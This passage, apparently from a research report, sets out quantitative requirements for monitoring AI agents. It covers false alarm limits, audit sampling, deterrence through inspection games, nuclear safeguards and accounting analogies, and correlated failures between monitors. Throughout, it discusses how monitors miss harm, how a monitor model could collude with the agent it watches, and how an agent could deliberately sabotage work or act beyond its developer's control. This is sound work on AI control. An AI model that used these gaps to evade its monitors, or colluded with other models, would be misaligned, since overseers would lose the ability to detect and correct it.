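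An officer with time for 100 false alarms a day could tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 events. But then only about 2% of the alarms would be real, even if the program caught every break-in, and Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring them all. Keeping the officer's trust would take a limit a hundred times as strict, one false alarm per 100,000 events. At that rate, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real if the program caught every break-in, and 58% if it caught only 70% of them.

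Axelsson supported the stricter limit with studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, as he had no experiments on security staff. Those studies suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. If an AI developer required half of its audited flags to be genuine, the permitted false alarm rate in the example would drop from 0.1% to about 0.002%.

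That is probably stricter than a developer needs. Axelsson's officer had other duties, while a developer can employ people whose whole job is to read 50 cases carefully. The developer can also mix staged attacks into their queue. If ten of the 50 cases were staged, reviewers would regularly see something that deserved an alarm, but the staged cases would take up a fifth of their capacity. Experiments are needed to determine how often reviewers err, but their time limits how many cases they can review, however attentive they are.

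A false alarm rate also needs a unit. If the rate is 0.1% per action, a session contains 200 actions, and false alarms are independent, 18% of harmless sessions will contain at least one. Axelsson acknowledged that he had avoided this issue by fixing his unit at ten records. The limit on a monitor's false alarm rate should apply to whatever a reviewer opens, which may be a single action or a whole transcript.

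### Why a requirement needs both numbers

A monitor's threshold determines both its recall and its false alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. At one end the monitor flags nothing and both rates are zero, and at the other it flags everything and both are 100%. A monitor that flagged cases at random would lie on the straight line between the two ends. A 90% recall figure is therefore uninformative without the false alarm rate, because flagging 90% of cases at random would also achieve it on average.

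In the results for auto mode, the first stage alone has 93.4% recall with 8.5% false alarms, and the full two-stage check has 83% recall with 0.4% false alarms. A developer can reach any point on the line between these two by choosing at random, for each action, whether to use one stage or both. To raise recall from 83% to 90%, it would use the first stage alone for about two-thirds of the actions, and the false alarm rate would rise to about 5.9%, about fifteen times that of the full check.

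The developer could instead bring the full check's false alarm rate down to the example's limit of 0.1% by passing on a random quarter of its flags, but recall would fall to about 21%. Axelsson uses lines of this kind as a check, since a detector that performs worse than a random mixture of two others isn't worth having. A well-chosen threshold would very likely give higher recall than 21%, but the published figures do not show how much higher. Anthropic also did not design auto mode to supply a queue of cases for reviewers.

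The area under the curve, which researchers often use as a summary, can be misleading for a monitor on agents because it mostly reflects false alarm rates of 10%, 30% or 60%, which no developer could use. Suppose monitor X has 95% recall at a false alarm rate of 5% but only 40% at 0.1%, while monitor Y has 85% and 80% at the same rates. X could easily have the larger area, yet Y would catch twice as many harmful actions at 0.1%, the rate reviewers can handle. A usable requirement specifies one point on the curve, such as at least 90% recall at a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%.

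Axelsson compared published test results with his own requirement and found that several systems had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close. In tests for DARPA, the US defence research agency, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new, while false alarm rates stayed the same. Axelsson suspected that the false alarm rates held steady only because the testers had not varied the ordinary traffic. The results are more than 25 years old, but that doubt about them still applies.

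When a developer adopts a new model or gives its AI agents a new kind of task, the agents' ordinary work changes, and the monitor's false alarm rate may change too. The new rate is easy to measure because nearly all actions are harmless, so it is almost exactly the share of current traffic that the monitor flags. Recall is much harder to update because nobody knows how many harmful actions went unflagged.

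### Limits on needless shutdowns

False alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns as well as take up reviewers' time. Process engineers call a shutdown without an emergency a spurious trip. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand compare how industry standards treat these trips. IEC 61508 classes them as safe failures because the plant ends up in a safe state. IEC 61511, the corresponding standard for the process industries, requires engineers to estimate the rate of spurious trips and consider it when choosing a design, but does not specify how. An ISO report for the petroleum sector calls for a balance between safety and production, confirmed by analysis.

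The consultancy Risknowlogy invented a scale for this purpose, the spurious trip level, modeled on the safety integrity levels described earlier. At level 1, the protection system has a probability between 0.01 and 0.1 of acting without cause, and each further level divides that range by ten. The scale has no top level, because the level a company needs depends on what a shutdown costs. In one sample calibration, a company requires level 1 where a needless shutdown would cost €100,000 to €500,000, and level 6 where it would cost €20 million to €50 million. A shutdown system then has to meet both a safety integrity level, which limits how often it fails to act, and a spurious trip level, which limits how often it acts needlessly.

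AI developers now have systems that work like a trip. During its evaluations of new models, Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of the test environment. When the classifier flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Suppose a developer used a monitor like this on ordinary tasks of 500 actions each. If the false alarm rate were 0.4% per action and false alarms were independent, the monitor would end 87% of harmless tasks before they were finished. To end no more than 1% of them, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.002% per action.

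The permitted false alarm rate therefore depends on what a flag sets in motion. The last two rows of the table use invented tolerances.

| What happens after a flag | What the developer can tolerate | Highest false alarm rate per action |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews it | 50 audits per million actions | 0.005% |
| A filter discards 95% of flags and a person reviews the rest | 50 audits per million actions | 0.1% |
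| The system ends a 500-action task | 1% of harmless tasks lost | 0.002% |
| The agent has to retry one action | 1% of harmless actions retried | 1% |

The industrial precedent is more useful for writing requirements than for predicting whether a system will meet them. Many spurious trips come from faulty components, whose failure rates engineers can estimate, but a monitor's false alarms come from harmless work that looks harmful, so they cluster in certain kinds of work. A security team whose agents legitimately search for software flaws might lose several tasks a day to false alarms while other teams lose none. The average would look acceptable, but the security team would have a good reason to ask for an exemption. A developer should therefore limit false alarms for each kind of work as well as in total.

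Stopping can also be unsafe. Stopping and restarting a chemical plant are among the most dangerous things its operators do. Similarly, if a monitor halts an agent halfway through moving a database, the data may be left in a worse state than if the agent had finished.

### Random audits and audits by score

Reviewers who can audit 50 actions a week can pick those the monitor scores highest (directed audits) or pick at random. Directed audits work far better for rare harms that the monitor can recognise. In the running example, if one of the week's million actions is harmful, a reviewer has up to a 90% chance of seeing it with directed audits, compared with 0.005% with random audits.

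Random audits do better when there are many harmful cases, because the reviewers need to find only one to learn that something is wrong. Let *q* be the share of cases that they review, *h* the probability that they recognise a harmful case when they see it, and *k* the number of harmful cases. Each harmful case escapes with probability 1 − *qh*, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *qh*)^*k*.

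The table gives the value of *qh* needed for a 95% chance, and the number of reviews this implies if the reviewers recognise 80% of harmful cases.

| Harmful cases (*k*) | Required *qh* | Reviews per million actions if *h* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Impossible |
| 10 | 0.26 | About 324,000 |
| 100 | 0.03 | About 37,000 |

The first row is impossible because reviewers who read every action would still catch a single harmful case only 80% of the time. With 50 random audits a week, even perfect reviewers would have a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful action only if about 60,000 of the million actions were harmful.

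The same formula applies when a model reviews a random share of the traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) puts this share at 0.2% for one class of Anthropic's internal traffic. At that rate, about 1,500 harmful cases would have to occur for a perfect monitor to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Requiring reviewers to catch at least one case is also weaker than requiring the detection probability *D* of the previous section. With 100 harmful cases and a *qh* of 0.03, the reviewers find about three and miss about 97. That is good enough if the first discovery leads the developer to find the others and undo the damage, but not if each case does irreversible harm.

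Random audits are still worth some of the reviewers' time because they include cases the monitor scored low. If the monitor fails to recognise a whole class of misconduct, reviewers will never find it through directed audits, however many flags they read. Random audits can reveal it if it is common.

Financial auditors combine the two approaches. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the US regulator of company auditors, tells them to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, including any item that could by itself contain an error larger than they can tolerate. They sample the rest so that every remaining item has a chance of selection, and can first sort these items into similar groups to make the sample more efficient.

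An AI developer could divide its audits in the same way. It would review every action that could destroy something irreplaceable, preferably before the action runs, and use most of the remaining time to review the actions with the highest scores. If it kept ten of the 50 weekly slots for random audits, the false alarm limit would fall from 0.1% to 0.08%. If all 520 random audits in a year found only harmless actions, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of actions were harmful. That still allows nearly 6,000 harmful actions a week, so the ten slots would be more useful for auditing kinds of work where the monitor is untested than for sampling all actions evenly.

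Sampling can also miss problems however large the sample is. An auditor who samples recorded debts will not find a debt that the company never recorded. According to the PCAOB standard, auditors can even check every item and still miss a misstatement, because they used the wrong test for the purpose or failed to recognise what they saw. Similarly, a monitor that checks logged actions will not find an action that was never logged. A developer has to look for such actions elsewhere, for example by comparing the log with the servers' own records of what changed.

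### When the inspected party can choose

The calculations so far treat the number of harmful attempts as fixed, but people who know they may be checked may decide not to break the rules. Game theorists study this effect using models called inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these models to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and their later spread to accounting, insurance and environmental protection.

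In a simple version, the inspected party gets nothing if it obeys the rules. If it breaks them, it makes a gain when the inspector misses the violation and suffers a loss when the inspector detects it. With a detection probability *D*, the expected value of breaking the rules is

(1 − *D*) × gain − *D* × loss.

This is negative, and obedience is the better choice, exactly when

*D* > gain ÷ (gain + loss).

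If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from the violation, any detection probability *D* above 10% makes obedience the better choice. If the gain is 99 times the loss, *D* has to exceed 99%. If there is no loss from being caught, even perfect detection doesn't make obedience the better choice.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies this reasoning to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If a ticket cost €4 and the fine were €80, checking one passenger in 20 would make fare dodging as expensive on average as paying. He reports that the city's real figures came close to this rule, but that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. He suggests this may be partly because regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors, whereas the calculation only works if the checks are unpredictable.

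If every passenger paid, the transport company could save money by dismissing its inspectors, but then passengers would stop paying. Some passengers therefore always cheat in the stable outcome of the game. An inspector can avoid this outcome by credibly announcing a plan and keeping to it even when the checks find nothing. Avenhaus shows this for an arms control model in which the inspected state obeys the treaty once the inspector has committed to a sufficiently strict test. An AI developer loses this advantage if it cuts its audits because they have found nothing.

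A developer that can audit only a fixed number of flags must also decide when to audit. Von Stengel (2014) generalises a classic game in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer period. A developer that audited the first 50 flags of each week, for instance, might have no audits left by Thursday. It could avoid this by reserving some audits for each day or by choosing flags at random from the whole week.

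False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish obedience. If an obedient party faces a false alarm with probability *α* and each one carries a penalty *c*, the condition becomes *D* > (gain + *αc*) ÷ (gain + loss). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the threshold is 20% without false alarms. If one obedient act in ten leads to a false alarm with a penalty of 2, the threshold rises to 24%.

In another of Avenhaus's models, the violator's gain grows until detection, so a faster inspection can deter more even if it is no more accurate. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails to serve its purpose.

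None of this work concerns AI. An agent fits the model only if it chooses whether to misbehave, has some idea of its chances of being caught, and prefers to avoid the consequences. Accidents don't meet the first condition. An agent that misreads "clean up old branches" isn't weighing a gain against a penalty, so a higher detection probability will not change how often it makes the mistake.

For deliberate misconduct, the loss would have to be something like shutdown, retraining or narrower access. Whether any of these deters a given model is an open question, and the game can't answer it because the payoffs are inputs. Training penalises behaviour, but it works by changing the model, and penalising flags may teach the model to avoid flags instead of misconduct. The agent's gain from misconduct is just as uncertain. If a successful act would put the agent beyond its developer's control, the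 developer could not penalise it later, and the required *D* would be close to 1.

The argument for deterrence is stronger when many copies of one model follow the same policy. If monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting each harmful act, and detections are independent, a policy that leads to 100 such acts has a 99% chance of exposure. The developer can then withdraw every copy at once, which is a heavier penalty than most human offenders face. But this argument covers only repeated acts, and the copies would still have to care about the penalty.

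The evidence is therefore too weak for a developer to count on penalties to deter attempts. It should set *a*, the number of attempts in the earlier formula, to the value it would expect if penalties had no effect. If penalties do reduce attempts, rather than just moving them to less well monitored tasks, the true risk will be lower than calculated.

### Sample sizes in nuclear safeguards

International nuclear inspectors had to turn a verbal goal into numbers long before AI developers did. Their agreements with governments called for timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group spent several years working out how to quantify this goal. It identified four terms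 that needed numbers: the significant quantity, the time allowed for detection, the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm. A developer whose target is a "low" risk would need to set numbers for much the same four terms.

The significant quantity tells inspectors how many items a government would have to falsify. They divide it by the amount of material in one container and round up. If *k* is the result, *N* the number of containers and *β* the accepted probability of missing the diversion, the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, calculates the sample size as

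*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*k*)).

This is the random audit formula solved for the number of reviews, assuming that inspectors recognise every falsified item they check. It is an approximation, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that the exact number is at most three items smaller in cases relevant to safeguards.

*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented but representative example of a plant with 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each holding 60 kilograms of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 75 kilograms, so at least two cylinders would have to be short for that much to be missing. The next table applies the IAEA's three usual verification levels to this plant and to a million agent actions, of which 100 are harmful. The last column shows how heavy a penalty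 each level relies on under the deterrence condition.

| Level | Detection probability | Cylinders to check | Agent actions to check | Loss needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 53 of 500 | 2,229 of 1,000,000 | More than 4 times the gain |
| Medium | 50% | 147 of 500 | 6,908 of 1,000,000 | More than the gain |
| High | 90% | 342 of 500 | 22,763 of 1,000,000 | More than a ninth of the gain |

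A 20% chance of detection can make sense against a government that would face severe penalties if caught. But if a party may not respond to penalties, the 20% chance offers no assurance beyond stopping one diversion in five. This is the main reason not to copy the agency's percentages. Even its low level would require about 45 times the 50 weekly audits in the running example.

Some of the agency's practices are easier to adopt. The IAEA distinguishes the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability of identifying it as false, and cautions that an inspection's actual detection rate can be lower than its nominal rate. It sets the false alarm probability before running the tests, usually at about 1%, to limit how many discrepancies inspectors have to investigate. It also carries out random inspections at short notice in plants that must declare their operations almost as they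 happen, so the operator commits to a record before knowing which part inspectors will check. A developer can get the same effect by drawing the sample only after storing its agents' logs where the agents cannot alter them.

The worst-case rule is perhaps the most useful part. A government could take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. Taking a lot from a few leaves fewer false items for inspectors to select, while taking a little from many makes each one harder to identify. Bevill and colleagues calculate the detection probability across the whole range and report the lowest, assuming the diverter will choose it. They extend the method to diversions that draw on several kinds of material at once, and in their example plant the worst case is only 11.2%. This combined worst case can never be higher than the worst case for any single kind of material. Similarly, a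 monitor for AI agents that meets a detection target separately for coding, research and administration may not meet it for a plan that involves all three.

The formula relies on physical facts that have no counterpart in software. A bomb needs a minimum amount of material, so *k* has a minimum too, and inspectors can weigh a cylinder to see whether anything is missing. An agent may need only one command to do serious harm, and no equivalent measurement would reveal it. With *k* = 1 and a 95% target, the formula requires reviewing 95% of all actions. In practice only an automatic monitor can do that, and almost all the uncertainty is then about whether the monitor recognises the harm. Safeguards sampling is therefore much better suited to slow, cumulative misconduct, such as an agent slightly corrupting many experiments, than to single destructive acts.

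### The audit risk model in accounting

The way accountants solve for a permitted miss rate is even closer to the derivation of *D*. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter. It depends on the inherent risk that such a misstatement arises, the control risk that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch it, and the detection risk that the auditor's procedures miss it. The higher the first two risks are, the lower the auditor has to keep the third.

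In *AS 2315*, the PCAOB writes this as a product. It splits detection risk between broad analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's figures with expectations, and detailed tests of individual items. The permitted risk for the detailed tests is

TD = AR ÷ (IR × CR × AP),

where AR is the audit risk that the auditor will accept, IR the inherent risk, CR the control risk and AP the risk that the analytical procedures miss the error. Say the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets the inherent risk at 100%. If the company's controls would miss half of such errors and the analytical procedures 30%, the detailed tests may miss 33%. If the auditor gives the other safeguards no credit, the detailed tests may miss only 5%.

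Auditing's rule for giving credit to controls would suit AI monitoring well. An auditor must test a company's controls before relying on them, and otherwise assumes the maximum control risk. Similarly, a developer would assume that an untested monitor catches nothing, however well designed it seemed. The PCAOB also says that the model is not a complete formula. The model assumes that the risk of using the wrong test or failing to recognise an error is negligible, but for AI monitors, failing to recognise the harm is a large part of the risk.

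The model also works better for errors than for deception. When auditors find $3,000 of overstatement in a sample of 50 items out of 1,000, they usually project $60,000 for the whole account. This is reasonable for mistakes spread through the books, but a sample without a catastrophe gives little evidence about whether one is possible. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns auditors against focusing on the risk of error and overlooking how managers could commit or conceal fraud. The PCAOB likewise says that finding fraud ordinarily calls for a broader reassessment than finding an error. A confirmed case of deliberate sabotage by an AI agent should also prompt a broader reassessment. Every copy of the AI model has the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so one case is evidence about all of them.

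Suppose a developer will let 1% of harmful attempts go undetected, its blocking monitor misses 17%, and its offline monitor misses 20% of those. Human audits may then miss at most 0.01 ÷ (0.17 × 0.20), or 29%, of the attempts that got past both monitors. This limit is hard to meet because both monitors have classified these attempts as harmless, so reviewers can find them only by auditing at random, and 50 random audits in a million actions would find almost none. Financial auditors can rely on a modest sample because they examine the largest items separately, and small errors matter only when there are many of them.

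The PCAOB's model also treats its component risks as independent. If the offline monitor missed everything the blocking monitor missed, it would add nothing, and the human audits could miss only 0.01 ÷ 0.17, or about 6%.

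## Combining monitors whose errors are related

A developer whose monitor misses too much can add a second one. How much this helps depends on how often the second monitor misses the same cases as the first and how the developer combines their verdicts.

### Flagging when either objects, or only when both do

Suppose two monitors each have 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and assume for now that their errors are independent. If the system flags an action when either monitor flags it, the system misses a harmful action only if both monitors do, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But the false alarm rate rises to about 2%, because either monitor can raise a false alarm. If the system flags an action only when both monitors flag it, the false alarm rate drops to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%, but recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

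The filters described earlier follow the "both" rule, since a case reaches a person only if the monitor and the filter both flag it. Only the "both" rule stays under the earlier audit example's 0.1% limit on false alarms. The "either" rule suits actions that nobody can undo, where a miss does far more harm than a retry. A developer can combine the rules, for example by using "either" for deletions and "both" for everything else.

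### Misses with a common cause

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of two pressure sensors that share one connection to a pipe. If solids plug the connection, both sensors give a wrong reading, however reliable each is on its own.

The usual way to calculate with such failures is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into a share *β* that has a common cause and hits every component at once, and a remainder that is independent. For two monitors that each miss a share *q* of harmful actions, the pair's miss rate under the "either" rule is approximately

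*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and a fifth of those misses have a common cause, both monitors miss the same 2% of actions. Each also misses another 8% independently, so both miss a further 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% by chance. The pair therefore misses about 2.6% of harmful actions, compared with 1% if all the misses were independent.

False alarms can have common causes too. The next table assumes that a fifth of them do.

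| Rule | Miss rate, independent | Miss rate, a fifth shared | False alarm rate, independent | False alarm rate, a fifth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either objects | 1% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Flag only if both object | 19% | 17.4% | 0.01% | 0.21% |

Shared errors slightly reduce the type of error each rule is worse at preventing, but greatly increase the type it is better at preventing. The "both" rule raises twenty times as many false alarms as it would if the monitors' errors were independent, so it no longer meets the 0.1% limit.

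In a risk budget, the second monitor reduces the estimated risk by less than its recall alone suggests. The earlier worked example required a detection probability *D* of 0.99 to keep serious harms to 0.001 a year. Two independent monitors with 90% recall would just meet this requirement if every other stage were perfect. If they shared a fifth of their misses, they would allow about 0.0026 serious harms a year. Each monitor would then have to miss no more than about 4.4% of harmful actions to meet the 0.001 target.

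The table below shows how quickly the credit shrinks when each monitor misses 10%.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Miss rate of the pair | Reduction due to the second monitor | Lowest miss rate with any number of monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10 times | 0% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 7 times | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 3.8 times | 2% |
| 40% | 4.4% | 2.3 times | 4% |
| 100% | 10% | None | 10% |

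The last column shows the miss rate due to shared misses, which adding more monitors of the same kind does not reduce. When 20% of each monitor's misses are shared, a third monitor lowers the overall miss rate only from 2.6% to 2.05%, so it is hardly worth running.

A fifth is more than engineers have traditionally assumed for hardware. According to Rausand, the checklist in IEC 61508 has about 40 questions, on topics such as physical separation and staff training, and gives a *β* between 1% and 10% for sensors. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, checked such assumptions against about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They arrived at values of 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook, and concluded that earlier reliability predictions for duplicated equipment may have been too optimistic.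 The rates also differed greatly between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment. A developer therefore has to measure *β* on its own monitors rather than take it from a handbook.

The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every component. With five monitors, it cannot represent a common cause that makes only three of them miss a case. Rausand also points out that lowering *β* in the formula turns shared failures into independent ones instead of removing them. These defects are small for two monitors, and identifying the common causes is a harder problem.

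### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers in the 1980s hoped to get reliable programs by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and was then run on a million random tests.

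Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers made the same mistakes even when they worked at different universities. For example, several checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even without any contact.

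Developing monitors separately does not make their errors independent, because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 90% of harmful actions are easy to recognise and each monitor misses 2% of them, while 10% are hard and each monitor misses 82%. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both monitors miss about 6.8% of all harmful actions, nearly all of them hard ones. A developer can't detect this overlap from each monitor's recall alone, but can measure it by running both monitors on the same staged attacks and counting the attacks that both miss.

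Knight and Leveson tested a single problem and concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the calculation that assumes independence predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the technique still attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, against about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake, calculating the wrong circle around three points. Changing the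 agent or the language did not remove the overlap. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that could be compared, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still helped, cutting the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 over all possible groups of three programs. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence in favour of the technique. But the mean is heavily affected by one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total, and voting neutralises a program like that. At the 95th percentile, voting made little difference, with 429 failures for a single program and 419 for a group of three. Voting protected against faults peculiar to one program, but hardly at all against the mistake that many programs shared.

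### How often language models make the same errors

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when language models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 gave the right answer.

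*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. This makes choosing monitors harder, because the models with the lowest miss rates are likely to share the most misses.

Monitors usually answer yes or no, and two such monitors that err on the same case make the same error. The useful measure is therefore how often they err on the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine language models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

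All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independence would predict fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors, written *φ*, was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of models. For nine models the result is about 2.2. However many models join, it can't exceed 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of the same kind for any panel whose members' errors have the same positive correlation.

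The vote of all nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one pair in eleven.

The same correlation would substantially reduce the benefit of a second monitor in the running example. For two monitors with miss rate *q* and correlation *φ* between their misses, the joint miss rate is *q*² + *φq*(1 − *q*). With *q* at 10% and *φ* at 0.39, the pair misses 4.5%, which corresponds to a common-cause share of about 40%. The second monitor would cut misses by little more than half.

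This figure is only a rough guide. People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, and the models were wrong on about a third of the pairs, far more often than a useful monitor would be. Judging sentences is also a different task from reading an agent's commands. But shared difficulty, as measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the gap between the actual and the predicted accuracy on this set. The models seem to share weaknesses that have little to do with what people find hard. A developer would therefore be unwise to guess which cases its monitors will miss together from how hard those cases look.

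### Counting sources instead of votes

All of these comparisons gave every model the same text. Most monitoring systems also show each monitor the same record of what the agent did. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, instead varied what each monitor reads.

In the experiment, an agent proposes to pay a supplier, and monitors check the recipient, account, amount and reference before the payment goes through. The correct details appear in the supplier's invoice, the vendor record in the company's accounting system and the supplier's web portal, and each monitor reads only one of these sources. Pairing each of four small open-weight models with each source gives twelve monitors. A monitor can miss a fraud by approving it, or raise a false alarm by blocking a correct payment. Zanolini tested for both errors under deliberate attempts to mislead the monitors.

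If the invoice is false, every monitor that checks the payment against it will find that the details match. Three excellent models will all approve the fraud for this reason, so they count as one monitor, and replacing them with better models doesn't help. A weaker model that reads the vendor record might notice the discrepancy.

The results fit this closely. The groups of monitors that reliably approved a fraud together always read the same source. Across both kinds of error, sharing a source predicted well which monitors failed together (a rank correlation of 0.70), while belonging to the same model family did not (0.01).

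Zanolini therefore proposes approving a payment only if the monitors in favour have read at least two different sources. He compared this rule with several vote-counting rules on new payments and tests, after preregistering his hypotheses and pass marks. At equal safety, with about 0.1% of frauds approved, the source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to the more accurate monitors, blocked 7.4%. A simple majority blocked 57%.

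Votes do worse because four monitors read each source, so one false record can mislead all four. An unweighted vote must therefore require at least five approvals to be safe against one false record. If several models tend to refuse correct payments, the vote often falls short of that threshold, even when the remaining monitors have checked two or three independent records. The source rule requires only two approvals based on different evidence.

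The drawback is that one stray approval alongside a false record is enough to let a fraud through. Requiring two approvals from outside any one source eliminated the remaining approved frauds but raised the share of correct payments blocked to 13.2%. The advantage over voting also shrank when Zanolini held back the tests aimed at one model family while tuning the rules. It stayed above the preregistered margin of five percentage points in only one of four such checks.

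No approval rule could pass the worst-case test, which required never approving a fraud and never blocking a correct payment in any condition of the experiment. In one condition, ten of the twelve monitors usually blocked correct payments, and the two that still approved them both read the invoice. A rule that accepts those two approvals would also approve a fraud with a false invoice, while a rule that rejects them blocks correct payments. Zanolini had committed in advance to report such an outcome as a negative result, and did.

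Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment with the vendor record solved the problem for every condition he had measured. The program can be wrong if the record is wrong, but it doesn't share the language models' weaknesses. With the program added, the source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best vote blocked 5.8%.

He later ran part of the material on larger models, without preregistration. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra approved a fraud only when the record they read was false. Those two and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in all 1,020 comparisons, so using models from three companies added nothing when they all read the same source. On the pool of Opus and Astra monitors, requiring approvals from two of the three sources produced no errors in the final test. Simpler votes also produced none, because these models rarely erred except when a record was false.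 Counting sources helps mainly when some of the monitors are unreliable.

Payments suit this method unusually well because a company already keeps several records of what it owes. The experiment used invented payments with sources that were independent by design. For a coding agent, most of the evidence is in one transcript. A second source might be the server's log of what changed, the results of tests the agent didn't write, or, for the user who asked for old branches to be deleted, the record of who last worked on each branch. Two logs that draw on the same underlying data would count as one source. Zanolini names the approval of code changes as a natural next test. Until someone runs it, the source rule is promising for agents in general but has been measured only on payments.

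### A monitor from the agent's own family

In April 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to monitor internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, by reading Mythos Preview's transcripts (*Alignment Risk Update*, 2026). AI companies have good reasons to monitor their models with other models of their own. They know these models best, and Anthropic had seen no sign of hidden goals in months of experience with Opus 4.6.

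The relationship between the monitor and the agent matters here because it can cause the monitor to fail in two ways. Similar training may give both models the same blind spot, so the monitor misses what is wrong with an action for the same reason the agent took it. Or the monitor may recognise the problem and deliberately let it pass, which is collusion. Anthropic writes that agents that rarely misbehave can help supervise others "provided we expect their alignment failures to be independent".

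Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions in tests, and there is a 5% chance that whatever led the agent to misbehave also stops the monitor from flagging it. The real miss rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%. Adding a second monitor with the same weakness lowers the rate to about 6%, even if the two monitors' other misses are independent, and adding more such monitors can't lower it below 5%. Tests with staged attacks can't measure this 5%, because the attacks come from people or other models rather than from the agent's own flaw.

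*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but model family made no difference in Zanolini's payment study. These findings are compatible, because the monitors in the payment study read different records and false evidence caused many of their errors. An agent and a monitor that work from the same transcript are closer to the situation in *Correlated Errors*. A monitor from another developer would therefore probably share fewer blind spots with the agent, though it would still share some, as the nine models from seven families did.

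Anthropic considers collusion unlikely and reports two checks for it. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from important settings, such as monitoring training and scoring behavioural tests. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts without relying on a model's scores, for example at random or by searching for particular text. They found few important misses and no sign that a model had deliberately falsified a score.

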